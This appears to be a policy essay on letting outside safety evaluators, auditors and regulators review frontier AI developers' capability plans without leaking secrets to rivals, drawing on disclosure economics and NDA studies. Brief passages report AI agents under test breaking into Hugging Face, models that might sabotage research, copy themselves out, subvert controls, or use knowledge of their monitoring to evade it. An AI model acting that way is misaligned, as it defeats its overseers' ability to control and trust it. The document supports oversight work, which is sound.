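# Showing frontier AI development plans to outside safety overseers without helping rival developers

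## What outside overseers need to see, and what a rival could gain

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Criminals could use these models to do serious damage, or the models could cause it by acting against their makers' intentions. A growing range of outsiders, called overseers here, now examines how the companies build and guard the models. These overseers include safety board members and people who work for testing organisations, audit firms or governments.

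Much of what an overseer needs is secret. Every developer has some form of capability plan, a non-public account of what it intends to train, when, by what methods, with how much compute (processing power), and what abilities it expects. Few documents would be more useful, either to an overseer judging the danger ahead or to a competing developer. The practical problem is to let overseers read the plan without competitors learning from it.

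### Why testing the finished model leaves gaps

Outsiders can examine a finished model without learning much about how its developer works. The developer gives testers access shortly before release, and they set the model tasks and report what it can do. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* traces the company's use of such tests back to GPT-4. Outside groups tested GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking.

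This suits a product that mainly endangers its buyer, such as a car or a toy. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argues that AI is different. A thief can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as soon as they exist. Employees can misuse a model before its release. A model with unintended goals could sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company while it is still being trained. METR adds that training is harder to undo than release, because a company can withdraw a model from its customers but the weights can still be stolen.

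The hidden period can last weeks or months, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They note that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement.

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that no examination of the final version could have caught this behaviour, because it arose well before a final version existed. The article also points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Even better tests of the released model would not show, for instance, whether the company's monitoring covers every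 internal use.

### What a capability plan contains

A development plan is more likely to be spread across budgets, research proposals, internal forecasts and meeting minutes than kept in a single document. Its contents fall into six parts, each useful to both overseers and rivals.

| Part | What it covers | What an overseer can judge from it | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Processing power for each training run; the split between internal use and customers | How big a jump in ability to expect; how far AI is taking over the research | The scale of the next model, long before release |
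| Data | Sources, machine-generated text, practice tasks | Whether dangerous knowledge or bad habits enter in training | A guide to which data is worth buying or making |
| Training methods | Algorithms, the order of stages, how the developer scores the model's attempts | Whether training rewards cheating or deception | Techniques that took many failed experiments to find |
| Schedule | Dates for training, internal use and release | Whether safety checks come before the risky steps | When to launch, hire or cut prices |
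| Forecast abilities | Expected test scores and new skills | Whether safeguards will be ready in time | Which lines of research are paying off |
| Planned safeguards | Monitoring, security, conditions for stopping | Whether the protection matches the forecast | Some safety know-how; for an attacker, a map of the defences |

Information about compute can be useful to both overseers and rivals. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose what share of their inference (running models, as opposed to training them) goes to internal work. A shift towards internal use can indicate how fast AI is automating AI research. The figure also helps outsiders forecast capabilities, because extra compute at run time can make a model far more capable than its training alone would suggest. But details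 about compute and how models are related can also reveal a company's research strategy or alert a competitor that a major new training run has begun.

Training methods are probably the hardest part to share. One question in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), an announcement of its work inside OpenAI, is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the controls on them. Answering it seems to require studying how the company rewards its models, which is just what a rival's engineers would like to know. An unnamed person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be evidence about risk, and that this leads to arguments (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

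The plan is also not enough by itself, since a company may not follow it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors access to model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and interviews with staff. Companies have already granted some of this access. In a pilot exercise in early 2026, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning.

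### Who the overseers are and what they can do

A safety board advises the developer's management. If the company's own rules give it a vote, it can also hold up a training run or a release. It doesn't have to tell the public anything to do its work, so in principle it can keep the developer's secrets confidential.

An evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, tests a developer's models or reviews the developer's evidence that they are safe. It can't stop the developer from doing anything, so its influence comes from publishing, and an evaluator that is not allowed to publish is in effect a consultant. An embedded evaluator is one whose staff work inside the company for weeks or longer, with access to internal systems.

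Auditors more formally check a company's claims and practices against its own policies, the law and agreed standards. Insurers, investors and large customers can then act on the auditors' conclusions without seeing the evidence. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing, where companies routinely show sensitive records to outsiders under controlled terms. The comparison suggests that similar procedures could work for AI, but a training plan may contain methods that a competitor could copy, which financial accounts seldom do.

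Regulators have the most power. Depending on the statute, they can demand documents, impose fines or block a product. Charnock and colleagues say California's SB 53 already requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Governments also run testing centres, which have technical staff but not necessarily a regulator's powers. A developer that shows its plans to such a centre has to consider who else in government will learn of them. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the main US centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently begun to report informally to a White House office.

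### How a secret could reach a competitor

An onward leak occurs when a developer's information passes from an overseer to a rival. In the crudest case, someone deliberately sells a document or hands it over out of conviction. Careless talk is harder to guard against. The frontier AI field is small, and the same evaluator may visit several developers in a year. If the evaluator innocently asks one of them, "Have you tried doing this earlier in training?", the listener can infer that another company has, and that it worked.

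Evaluators also change jobs, and one who joins a developer can still know which approaches failed elsewhere, even without taking any files. This route worries the companies most at present. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, though its sources described no case in which this had happened.

Outsiders can steal from an overseer even if its staff are loyal. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys, a credential that lets software call a model, and used up a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes it lost nothing sensitive and treated both events as near-misses. An evaluator that works with four developers holds material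 from all four, probably behind weaker defences than any of them can afford.

The last route is inference from a published report. Even if the report omits the details of an approach, it can reveal that the approach works, which saves a rival the effort of finding out. Anthropic had this in mind when it removed much of the evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with redactions "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

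It is uncertain how much rivals learn this way. Ajeya Cotra, who works on such investigations, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that competitors learn about each other's work mainly through public documents, since sharing details privately is socially and legally awkward. She also finds that these documents contain too little detail to be as useful as they could be, and would like competitors to learn more about methods for aligning and monitoring models. Leaking such methods may benefit the public even if it puts the developer at some disadvantage.

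### What a leak can damage, and what secrecy can

Developers tend to call information "sensitive" without distinguishing between three separate harms, which affect different people.

One harm is to the developer, which loses its lead and part of the return on its research if a competitor copies a technique. That loss is significant for firms seeking valuations in the trillions of dollars, but it falls on the developer rather than the public, and customers may even gain from the competition.

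A faster race harms the public, because companies that speed up together all have less time for safety work and everyone else bears the risk. Disclosure can cause this without revealing any technique. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a large shift of compute towards internal research could push competitors to accelerate their own research. A company might be happy to advertise its progress to investors and still prompt its rivals to speed up, so a developer's consent does not guarantee that disclosure is safe.

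The third harm is misuse by criminals or hostile states. They may want algorithms to build their own dangerous model, or details of a safeguard they hope to get around. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned AI model could use a description of its monitoring to evade it.

Different harms need different protections. A delay of some months removes much of a training schedule's commercial value, but it doesn't protect the description of a monitor that is still running. A ban on working for competitors is irrelevant if the reader is a foreign intelligence service.

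Secrecy can hide a dangerous ability or shoddy safety work. David Rein of METR found several new vulnerabilities when he spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, which Charnock and colleagues cite in favour of giving outsiders access. Secrecy can also leave the public more confident than the company is. In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to the commentator Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company wrote in the private version of its risk report that the factor plausibly did exceed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), whose evaluators had read the private version, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's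 early warning threshold.

None of this justifies full publication. METR, which argues for more openness, concedes that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection against theft.

### Trade secrets, non-disclosure agreements and redaction

A trade secret is information that has value because rivals lack it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unlike a patent, it needs no registration and has no fixed term. It doesn't protect against a rival who independently makes the same discovery, and protection ends when the information becomes public. Because the holder must take reasonable steps, even a developer willing to share its plan insists on written confidentiality terms. If it shows the plan to outsiders without conditions, a court may later decide that the plan was not a secret.

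The usual contract is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), in which the recipient promises not to pass on or misuse what it learns. Charnock and colleagues recommend NDAs, or non-public reports to regulators, for compute figures too revealing to summarise. An NDA binds only those who sign it, and it is mostly enforced after a leak, which the developer has to notice, trace to its source and sue over. Damages from a small nonprofit would not restore a lost lead. An NDA that is too broad can also stop an evaluator from warning anyone about a danger.

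Redaction removes material from a report before it reaches a wider audience. It commonly produces a private report for the developer or a regulator and a public report for everyone else. Brundage and colleagues would send the full text to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Redaction can protect against inference by the public, which an NDA cannot do because the public hasn't signed one. However, readers of the public version must take more of the conclusion on trust.

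### The position in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let in outside evaluators, but on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people and notes that Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These pilots are narrower. Apollo's lasts four months, and Transluce's lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief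 executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agreed, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI had admitted them without being forced to. Both companies connect their programmes with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of pledges that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators.

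## Arrow's disclosure paradox and how far it applies to oversight

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) is still the standard economic account of why the owner of a valuable secret hesitates to show it, even to an honest stranger. Arrow concluded that competition doesn't lead firms to produce and share the right amount of new knowledge. His argument concerns buyers and sellers, so only part of it applies to safety oversight.

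### Why information is hard to sell

Information often costs a lot to produce and very little to pass on. Once somebody has found a better way to make steel, the economy gains most if every steelmaker uses it. But people have little reason to pay for research if they expect to give the results away, so the discoverer will want to sell the method.

A discoverer who tries to sell a method faces two obstacles. The first customer can copy it at almost no cost and resell it, which ends the discoverer's monopoly. The second obstacle is that the method's "value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", in Arrow's words, and by then the purchaser has no need to pay. Later writers named this second problem the disclosure paradox. Customers who can't inspect the method may instead judge it by what similar information has been worth in the past. They then overpay for poor ideas and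 underpay for good ones, so the owners of the best ideas have the most reason not to sell.

Complete legal rights over a method would remove the paradox, because the seller could reveal it and still charge for its use. Arrow thought the law could provide only partial protection, because using information tends to reveal it, employees carry it from firm to firm, and it is hard to say where one piece of information ends and the next begins. In his example, an inventor who hears that a certain metal resists high heat may test chemically related metals, and no workable patent law would make him pay for the hint.

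### What changes when the reader is an overseer

An overseer pays nothing for a capability plan and doesn't intend to build a model with it, so there is no price to agree on and the valuation problem doesn't arise in its original form. The problem is instead that the overseer can't tell what the developer has left out. If a file contains no alarming experiments, perhaps nobody ran any, or perhaps somebody removed them. An overseer who has seen too little can refuse to give its assurance, just as a buyer can refuse to buy, but it may not know that it has reason to refuse.

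Sellers and developers also withhold information for different reasons. A seller holds back the best part of an idea to have something left to sell. A developer has reason to keep its best methods from rivals and its worst results from critics, and an overseer cannot tell from a gap in the plan which of these is missing. The overseer may then do as Arrow's uninformed buyer does and judge by the average, trusting a developer about as much as the industry's record warrants. This helps careless developers and hurts careful ones, which gives the careful ones a motive to show more if they can do so safely.

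An evaluator has no models of its own to improve, but what it learns can still leak to rivals who would copy it. Its staff may move to a rival, and rivals can learn from its reports where to look, much as the second inventor learned what to test from news of the heat-resistant metal.

A developer also gets less in return for the risk than a seller does. The seller is paid, while the developer can hope for a favourable report or easier relations with a regulator. The developer may therefore refuse to show an overseer its plan, even though the overseer is less likely than a buyer to misuse it.

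### Showing part of a secret

The paradox is most severe when the owner must reveal everything or nothing. *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) models a seller with no legal protection who gives away part of an idea and then sells the rest. Two companies are trying to develop the same product, and each profits only if it succeeds and the other fails. The seller's know-how raises a company's chance of success. Both companies can freely use whatever the seller discloses at the start, and then they bid for exclusive access to the rest.

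As an invented example, suppose that the profit at stake is $100 million, that the full know-how gives a company an 80% chance of success, and that the disclosed part alone gives each of the two companies a 50% chance. A company earns the profit only if it succeeds and its rival fails. The company that buys the rest of the know-how therefore expects 0.8 × 0.5 × $100 million = $40 million, and the other expects 0.5 × 0.2 × $100 million = $10 million. The seller can charge up to the $30 million difference, which is the $100 million profit multiplied by the 30 percentage points that the undisclosed part adds to the chance of success. Each further percentage point that the seller discloses lowers the price by $1 million.

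The seller still gives something away, because buyers don't know how much it has in reserve and a seller with nothing more to offer would claim to have plenty. A bond makes the disclosure convincing. The seller puts up money or other assets and forfeits them if the buyer's product earns nothing. A seller with a lot in reserve can risk a larger bond than one with little, which can't do much to help the product succeed and would often lose its bond. The smaller the bond, the more the seller has to disclose before buyers believe it, and without a bond a partial disclosure doesn't show that the seller has anything more to offer.

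Only part of this solution suits oversight. The seller reveals a sample to prove that the hidden part is valuable, but an overseer wants to know that the hidden part isn't dangerous, and even a generous sample is poor evidence of that. The bond suits oversight better. A developer could accept in advance a heavy penalty if an incident or a later inspection revealed that it had withheld something important. As in the model, the penalty would have to depend on an event that a court could verify.

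Anton and Yao contrast this with a model they published in 1994, in which the seller tells one company everything and still gets paid, because it can threaten to tell that company's competitor. An overseer that has read several developers' plans could make the same threat to each of them, and developers may dislike this even if they don't suspect it ever would. Anton and Yao (2004) explore why firms rely more on secrecy for more significant inventions. If AI developers behave in the same way, they will be least willing to volunteer the plans that most need review.

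Lawyers have usually proposed patents as the solution to the paradox. Michael Burstein, a law professor writing in the Texas Law Review (2012), objects that companies trade unpatented information all the time. They can do so because most information can be disclosed in part, unlike a stock tip, which a person either knows or doesn't. A company can, for example, say which diseases a drug molecule might treat while keeping the molecule's structure secret.

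His main example, drawn from interviews with a Boston biotech firm and from its documents, is a small company that wants a large one to develop its drug. The small company starts by discussing the disease, the market and how the compound acts. If the large company is interested, the two sign a confidentiality agreement and the small one shares more detailed data on how well the compound works. Once they have outlined a deal, it hands over the raw results, including toxicity results. It generally reveals the compound's structure only when they negotiate the final contract.

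Patents offer little protection here, since a competitor can often find a similar molecule that the patent doesn't cover. Burstein argues that reputation protects the small company, because only a few drug companies can run large trials and one that cheated would lose future deals. The small company also has a head start of several years, which a thief would struggle to close. The parties almost never go to court over the confidentiality agreement, but by signing it they show the rest of the industry that the talks are serious, which gives a cheater more to lose.

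Staged disclosure would let an AI developer describe what it expects a model to do before explaining how it will train it. But in Burstein's example the toxicity results come late, and a safety overseer needs their equivalent at the start. Reputation should restrain evaluators, because they deal with a handful of developers and could lose access to all of them after one known leak. It does less to prevent accidental leaks that nobody can trace. A head start probably protects less in AI than in drug development, because a rival that learns a training method can use it without years of clinical trials. Burstein offers his cases as proof that such strategies exist and makes no claim about how common they are.

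### Why people refuse to sign NDAs

Many of the people who hear the most ideas won't sign an NDA, even though it seems to answer the paradox directly by having the listener promise secrecy before hearing the idea. *The Circulation of Ideas in Firms and Markets* (Hellmann and Perotti, 2011) names venture capitalists (who fund young companies), academic researchers and Hollywood producers among those who routinely refuse.

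Burstein explains that a nondisclosure agreement can run into the same paradox it is meant to solve. A person who signs doesn't yet know what he is promising to keep secret. He may already have the same idea, and after signing he risks a lawsuit for using it. An investor who hears a thousand proposals a year and signs an agreement for each would end up with a thousand overlapping promises.

*Attracting Skeptical Buyers* (Anton and Yao, 2008) argues that sellers may even gain by waiving confidentiality. Courts can't easily tell whether a company stole an idea or developed it independently, so a company that hears an idea under an NDA runs some risk of paying damages for its own work, with little to gain if the idea is poor. In the model, sellers with strong ideas waive confidentiality to attract more bidders, and sellers with weak ideas have to do the same or reveal that their ideas are weak.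 The article cites a survey in which nearly half of 243 corporations required a waiver before looking at an unsolicited idea.

Listeners can also keep refusing to sign NDAs because they expect inventors to talk anyway, which means an inventor's threat to keep quiet isn't credible. In Hellmann and Perotti's model, it is always possible that nobody signs, however little the paperwork costs. Companies partly avoid this problem by employing people, because trade-secret law binds the whole staff like a collective NDA. But the idea then circulates only inside the firm, and the right person to develop it may work elsewhere. Giving outside evaluators employee-like access borrows from this solution, though they still answer to another employer.

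An evaluation organisation has less reason than an investor to refuse an NDA, because it sells no models and a developer can hardly accuse it of building a stolen method into its own product. But a reviewer who studies training methods at a university, or an engineer who hopes to return to industry, would risk a legal claim over ideas they already had. These may be the people best able to judge a capability plan, and a broad NDA would tend to drive them away. An agreement that lists what it covers, and exempts whatever the reviewer can show they already knew, should deter fewer of them.

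### Evidence from the sale of small businesses

NDAs are private contracts, so researchers rarely see who uses them or which deals they prevent, but online marketplaces for small internet businesses record what each seller required and what happened next. Gius (2023), in *Great Ideas (Don't) Sell Themselves*, studied auctions of early-stage start-ups in which a seller could require an NDA or have the marketplace verify the business's advertising revenue. NDAs put off many potential buyers and worked less well than verification.

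He also estimated that if every seller had access to verification and then all of them lost it, the number of start-ups sold would fall by 17%, but 63% of the potential gains from trade would disappear. The loss in gains is so much larger because the paradox affects the best ideas most, and these account for much of the value. In a related analysis of 900 agreements, *Do NDAs Help to Sell Ideas?*, Gius found that sellers who required an NDA were 24% more likely to share profit-and-loss statements, but received 29% fewer bids and were 6% less likely to sell.

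The largest study, *Markets for Acquisitions on Digital Platforms* (Gius, Kapacinskaite and Mare, July 2026), examined 246,661 businesses listed on the site Flippa between 2010 and 2024. Only 1.4% of the listings required an NDA, and those were for unusually solid businesses.

| | NDA required | No NDA |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of business | 4.0 years | 1.4 years |
| Average monthly revenue, where reported | $40,200 | $2,800 |
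| Share sold | 29.4% | 51.4% |
| Chance of sale by auction, adjusted | 44.3% | 56.9% |
| Chance of sale at a fixed price, adjusted | 33.7% | 30.2% |

The 22-percentage-point gap in the share of businesses sold exaggerates the effect of NDAs, because larger and older businesses are harder to sell anyway. After adjusting for age, revenue, industry, date and similar factors, Gius and colleagues found a gap of 7.7 points. About two thirds of this smaller gap arises because sellers who want an NDA tend to avoid auctions, which succeed more often than fixed-price listings. Auctions with an NDA drew about six fewer bids and were 13.6 points more likely to draw none.

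At a fixed price, listings with an NDA were slightly more likely to sell than those without. So NDAs seem to hurt sales when the seller needs many interested buyers, but do little or no harm when the seller negotiates with one buyer at a time, which is closer to a developer's dealings with an evaluator. Fixed-price sellers with an NDA also wrote longer descriptions and were 10.9 percentage points more likely to attach a profit-and-loss statement, but they were no more likely to attach customer lists, the material a competitor could most easily exploit.

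Among the businesses that sold, those with an NDA fetched higher prices. But they were also larger, and the comparison doesn't adjust for size, so it can't show that the NDA raised the price.

In October 2021 Flippa introduced standard NDA templates and legal help. Six months later it began automatically admitting buyers who had proved they could pay. Previously, sellers had approved each request by hand. NDA use rose from 1.08% of listings to 5.12%. Gius and colleagues had used earlier listings to identify the kinds of business most likely to want confidentiality, and in that group NDA use rose from 17.24% to 27.63%. More such businesses also joined the site. Fewer listings sold, but at higher prices, and the site's estimated commission income grew. This before-and-after comparison has no similar marketplace as a control, so other changes after 2021 may account for part of the result.

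The most useful lesson for AI oversight is probably that cheap, standard terms can bring in owners of sensitive information who had stayed away. A common access agreement might do the same for developers that now negotiate with each evaluator from scratch. The finding on verification is also encouraging, because buyers could rely on a figure the marketplace had confirmed without signing anything themselves. The public could rely in the same way on an evaluator that had checked a developer's claim. Secure hardware might replace an NDA in some cases.

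But these studies counted bids, documents and sales, not leaks, so they can't show whether the buyers who signed an NDA kept the secret. The stakes were also tiny compared with those in frontier AI development, with a median sale price on Flippa of $165. And the sellers were free to leave, unlike a developer facing a regulator.

Venture capital offers evidence of what happens to recipients who can't keep secrets. *The Value of Privacy and the Choice of Limited Partners* (Abuzov, Gornall and Strebulaev, 2025) studies the outside investors who put money into venture capital funds. After court rulings in late 2002, public investors could no longer promise confidentiality, and only the best-performing venture capitalists shut them out of new funds. The public investors lost $1.6 billion in returns, compared with the $14 billion they had committed to venture capital. They regained access partly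 through laws that reduced disclosure and partly through contracts that gave them less information. Where access is voluntary, an AI overseer with a duty to publish everything it learns could expect similar treatment, and the developers with the most to hide from rivals would probably be the first to exclude it.

### A simple model of the developer's choice

A developer that is free to refuse will weigh what it gains from a review against what it might lose. Let b be the benefit it expects from showing the plan, p the chance of an onward leak, and L its loss if a leak occurs. It volunteers the plan only if

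b > p × L.

The chance of a leak depends on how many people read the plan. Suppose that each of n reviewers leaks with probability r, independently of the others. One reviewer keeps the secret with probability 1 − r and all of them keep it with probability (1 − r)^n, so

p = 1 − (1 − r)^n.

The following figures are illustrative and are based on r = 0.2% and L = $500 million. No study described here provides a real value for r.

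| Reviewers | Chance of a leak | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2% | $6.0 million |
| 20 | 3.9% | $19.6 million |
| 50 | 9.5% | $47.6 million |

Each additional reviewer adds a little under $1 million to the developer's expected loss, so a developer that values the review at $20 million would accept 20 reviewers but refuse 50. The developer can also reduce L, the loss from a leak, by removing the plan's most valuable details. If a leak of the edited version would cost $63 million, 50 people could read it for the same expected loss as six people reading the full plan.

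The assumption of independence matters a lot. If all the reviewers read the plan on one server with a 1% chance of a break-in, the chance of a leak with six reviewers rises from 1.2% to 2.2%. Dropping three reviewers lowers it only to 1.6%, whereas securing the server would remove almost half the risk.

The formula also assumes that the secret is safe until the reviewers see it. At the same rate of 0.2%, a method known to 1,000 of the developer's employees would have an 86% chance of leaking. Employees may be far less likely to leak than that, but the developer should count only the risk that reviewers add. If the plan has a 50% chance of reaching rivals another way, the expected loss from the review falls by half.

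### When the public gains from a disclosure the developer would refuse

The developer's calculation leaves out the effects on everyone else. Suppose a review by six people is worth $3 million to the developer but carries an expected loss of $6 million, so the developer refuses. Suppose also that the review would lower the chance of an accident costing the public $100 billion by 0.1 percentage points, a benefit worth $100 million. By refusing, the developer avoids a net loss of $3 million, but society as a whole is about $97 million worse off than it would have been with the review.

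Society's gain may be even larger, because part of what the developer loses goes to rivals and their customers. Arrow notes that the difficulty of keeping information private helps spread existing knowledge. But it also discourages firms from producing new knowledge, which is a reason not to treat leaks as harmless.

Harm to third parties can reverse the result. A leaked plan might speed up the race between developers or help a criminal, and L includes neither of these harms. Suppose each leak did $1 billion of such harm. With six reviewers, the total expected cost would be about $18 million, still far below the combined benefit of $103 million. With fifty reviewers who found no more than the six did, it would be about $143 million, which exceeds the benefit. On these figures, a government would be justified in making the developer admit six reviewers but not fifty.

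A government that wants the six-person review can order it, or raise b by making such reviews a condition of public contracts. It could also insure the developer against a leak. Arrow warned that insurance weakens the motive to take care, as when a fire policy makes an owner careless. One remedy he discusses is to cover only part of the loss, which would leave the developer with a reason to guard the plan.

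These measures can get a developer to hand over a plan that is incomplete. In the model, the developer either shows the whole plan or hides it, but a developer under pressure can also cut the risky passages, which lowers L and makes it easier to comply, and hand over the rest. To find out what is missing, the overseer needs a source that the developer hasn't edited, such as the people who wrote the plan or the systems on which they are carrying it out.

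## Deciding which parts of a plan to show, and in what form

A developer does better to start with the decision the overseer has to make, then work out what evidence that decision requires. If it asks only which parts of its plan are secret, it will hold back many of the passages the overseer most needs. For a training run, the overseer mainly wants to know whether the new model could cross a danger threshold, whether the safeguards will be ready in time, and who would decide to stop the run.

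Most of the evidence the overseer needs contains no training code. To judge whether the model could cross a threshold, the overseer needs the developer's forecast, the size of the run compared with the last one, and some reason to trust the forecast. Old forecasts can provide that reason, because the overseer can compare them with what happened. A rival gains little from seeing them if the models they describe are already on sale. To judge the safeguards, the overseer needs test results for the monitoring and security, and the date by which each has to work. To learn who can stop the run, it needs the written rule and preferably the minutes of a meeting at which somebody used it.

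Apollo Research's pilot inside OpenAI starts from the safety question. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting controls, that models don't subvert controls in tough tests, that they haven't attempted to during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal an attempt. OpenAI agreed to supply evidence relevant to these claims, including partly trained versions of models, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, and behaviour its monitors had flagged.

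### Rating each line twice

Once the questions are settled, the overseer and the developer can each score every line of the plan from 0 to 3. The overseer should score how much the line would help answer a safety question, and the developer should score how much it would help a rival, because each knows more about what it is scoring. The developer can share in full any line that would help the overseer a lot and a rival very little, and withhold any line that would help only a rival. If a line scores high on both, the developer has to change the form of the information or restrict who reads it.

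Companies have already accepted a test of this kind in principle. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they manage risk. They made exceptions for information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but said they should still share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. The commitments don't say who decides what is disproportionate, but the two marks at least make a disagreement visible.

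A developer can start by roughly sorting a plan's contents into recipes and outcomes. Recipes are methods, data mixes and code, which a rival can copy. Outcomes are test scores, forecasts and counts of incidents, which show how well something worked but not how to do it. Outside experts mostly ask for outcomes. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* lists benchmark results, survey data, forecasts and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses).

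Sorting a plan into recipes to withhold and outcomes to show fails in some cases. An overseer may need to see how a developer rewards its model, even though that is a recipe. Outcomes can also help a rival, because learning that an approach works gives the rival a reason to try it.

### How much a rival gains from knowing that something works

The value of such a hint depends on how many other things the rival would have tried. Suppose a rival has twelve equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and can test one a month. It will need 6.5 months on average to find the one that works. If a published result rules out half the ideas, the average falls to 3.5 months, a saving of three months. A rival with enough compute to test four ideas at once would need 2 months without the hint and 1.3 with it, a saving of about three weeks. Such hints are therefore most useful to rivals that are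 short of compute.

The best-known case is OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with charts showing that its scores rose with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and with more time to reason. The company kept the training method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning. About four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores. Mark Chen, a research executive at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

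That fits the view that the outcome was enough to guide a capable rival. But DeepSeek may have been working on the idea before September, and OpenAI suspected it of training on OpenAI models' outputs, so nobody can say how much the charts helped it follow within four months. The scores may also exaggerate how far DeepSeek had caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

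DeepSeek published its recipe along with the model. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles. This was far easier than building a rival to o1, but the speed suggests that publishing a recipe saves other developers much more time than publishing a score.

### Why the gap between open and closed models is a poor guide

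Researchers regularly estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. These estimates don't necessarily measure how long a secret stays valuable.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with earlier closed models | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, with earlier closed models | 177 days |
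| Epoch AI's average, in Mozilla's September 2026 report | An index of many benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of the tasks that models can finish | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives both four-month figures, and the cybersecurity estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The choice of test matters a lot, and Cloutier and colleagues warn against comparing models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the period when it was written.

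Even a perfect measurement of the gap wouldn't show how much a leak would shorten it. A follower may be behind because it has fewer chips, which a stolen method wouldn't supply. The gap also reflects the help followers already get from published papers, new employees and the outputs of closed models. It might be longer under perfect secrecy, but nobody has observed that case.

The estimates also measure the time from one public release to another, but a plan concerns models that nobody outside the developer has seen. By August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that predicted text almost as well as Fable 5.2, which was its strongest released model in December. The rival a developer fears most is probably another closed developer, which may be only weeks behind and has the compute to use what it learns. To measure the effect of a leak, researchers would have to compare how long rivals took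 to match leaked methods with how long they took to match similar methods that hadn't leaked.

### Ranges, ratios, thresholds and answers

A developer can often reduce what a rival would learn from a line of the plan while keeping that line useful to the overseer. The simplest way is to replace a number with a range, which can cover every value that would lead to the same decision. For example, if the same safeguards would apply to any training run between two and four times the size of the last, the overseer doesn't need to know that the real figure is three.

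A ratio, such as "three times the last run", shows the size of the jump without revealing the absolute figure. But a rival that learns how big the last run was can calculate that figure.

The developer can also disclose only whether a figure is above or below a threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many far fewer, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The report points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. McCandlish gave no exact figure, but competitors could still learn that they had overestimated Anthropic's compute and that better algorithms explained much of its progress.

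His disclosure also shows how a threshold can mislead an overseer, because some of the world's most capable models were below it. Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger training runs are the way to make AI more capable. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10²⁵, but that will also go out of date if algorithms keep improving.

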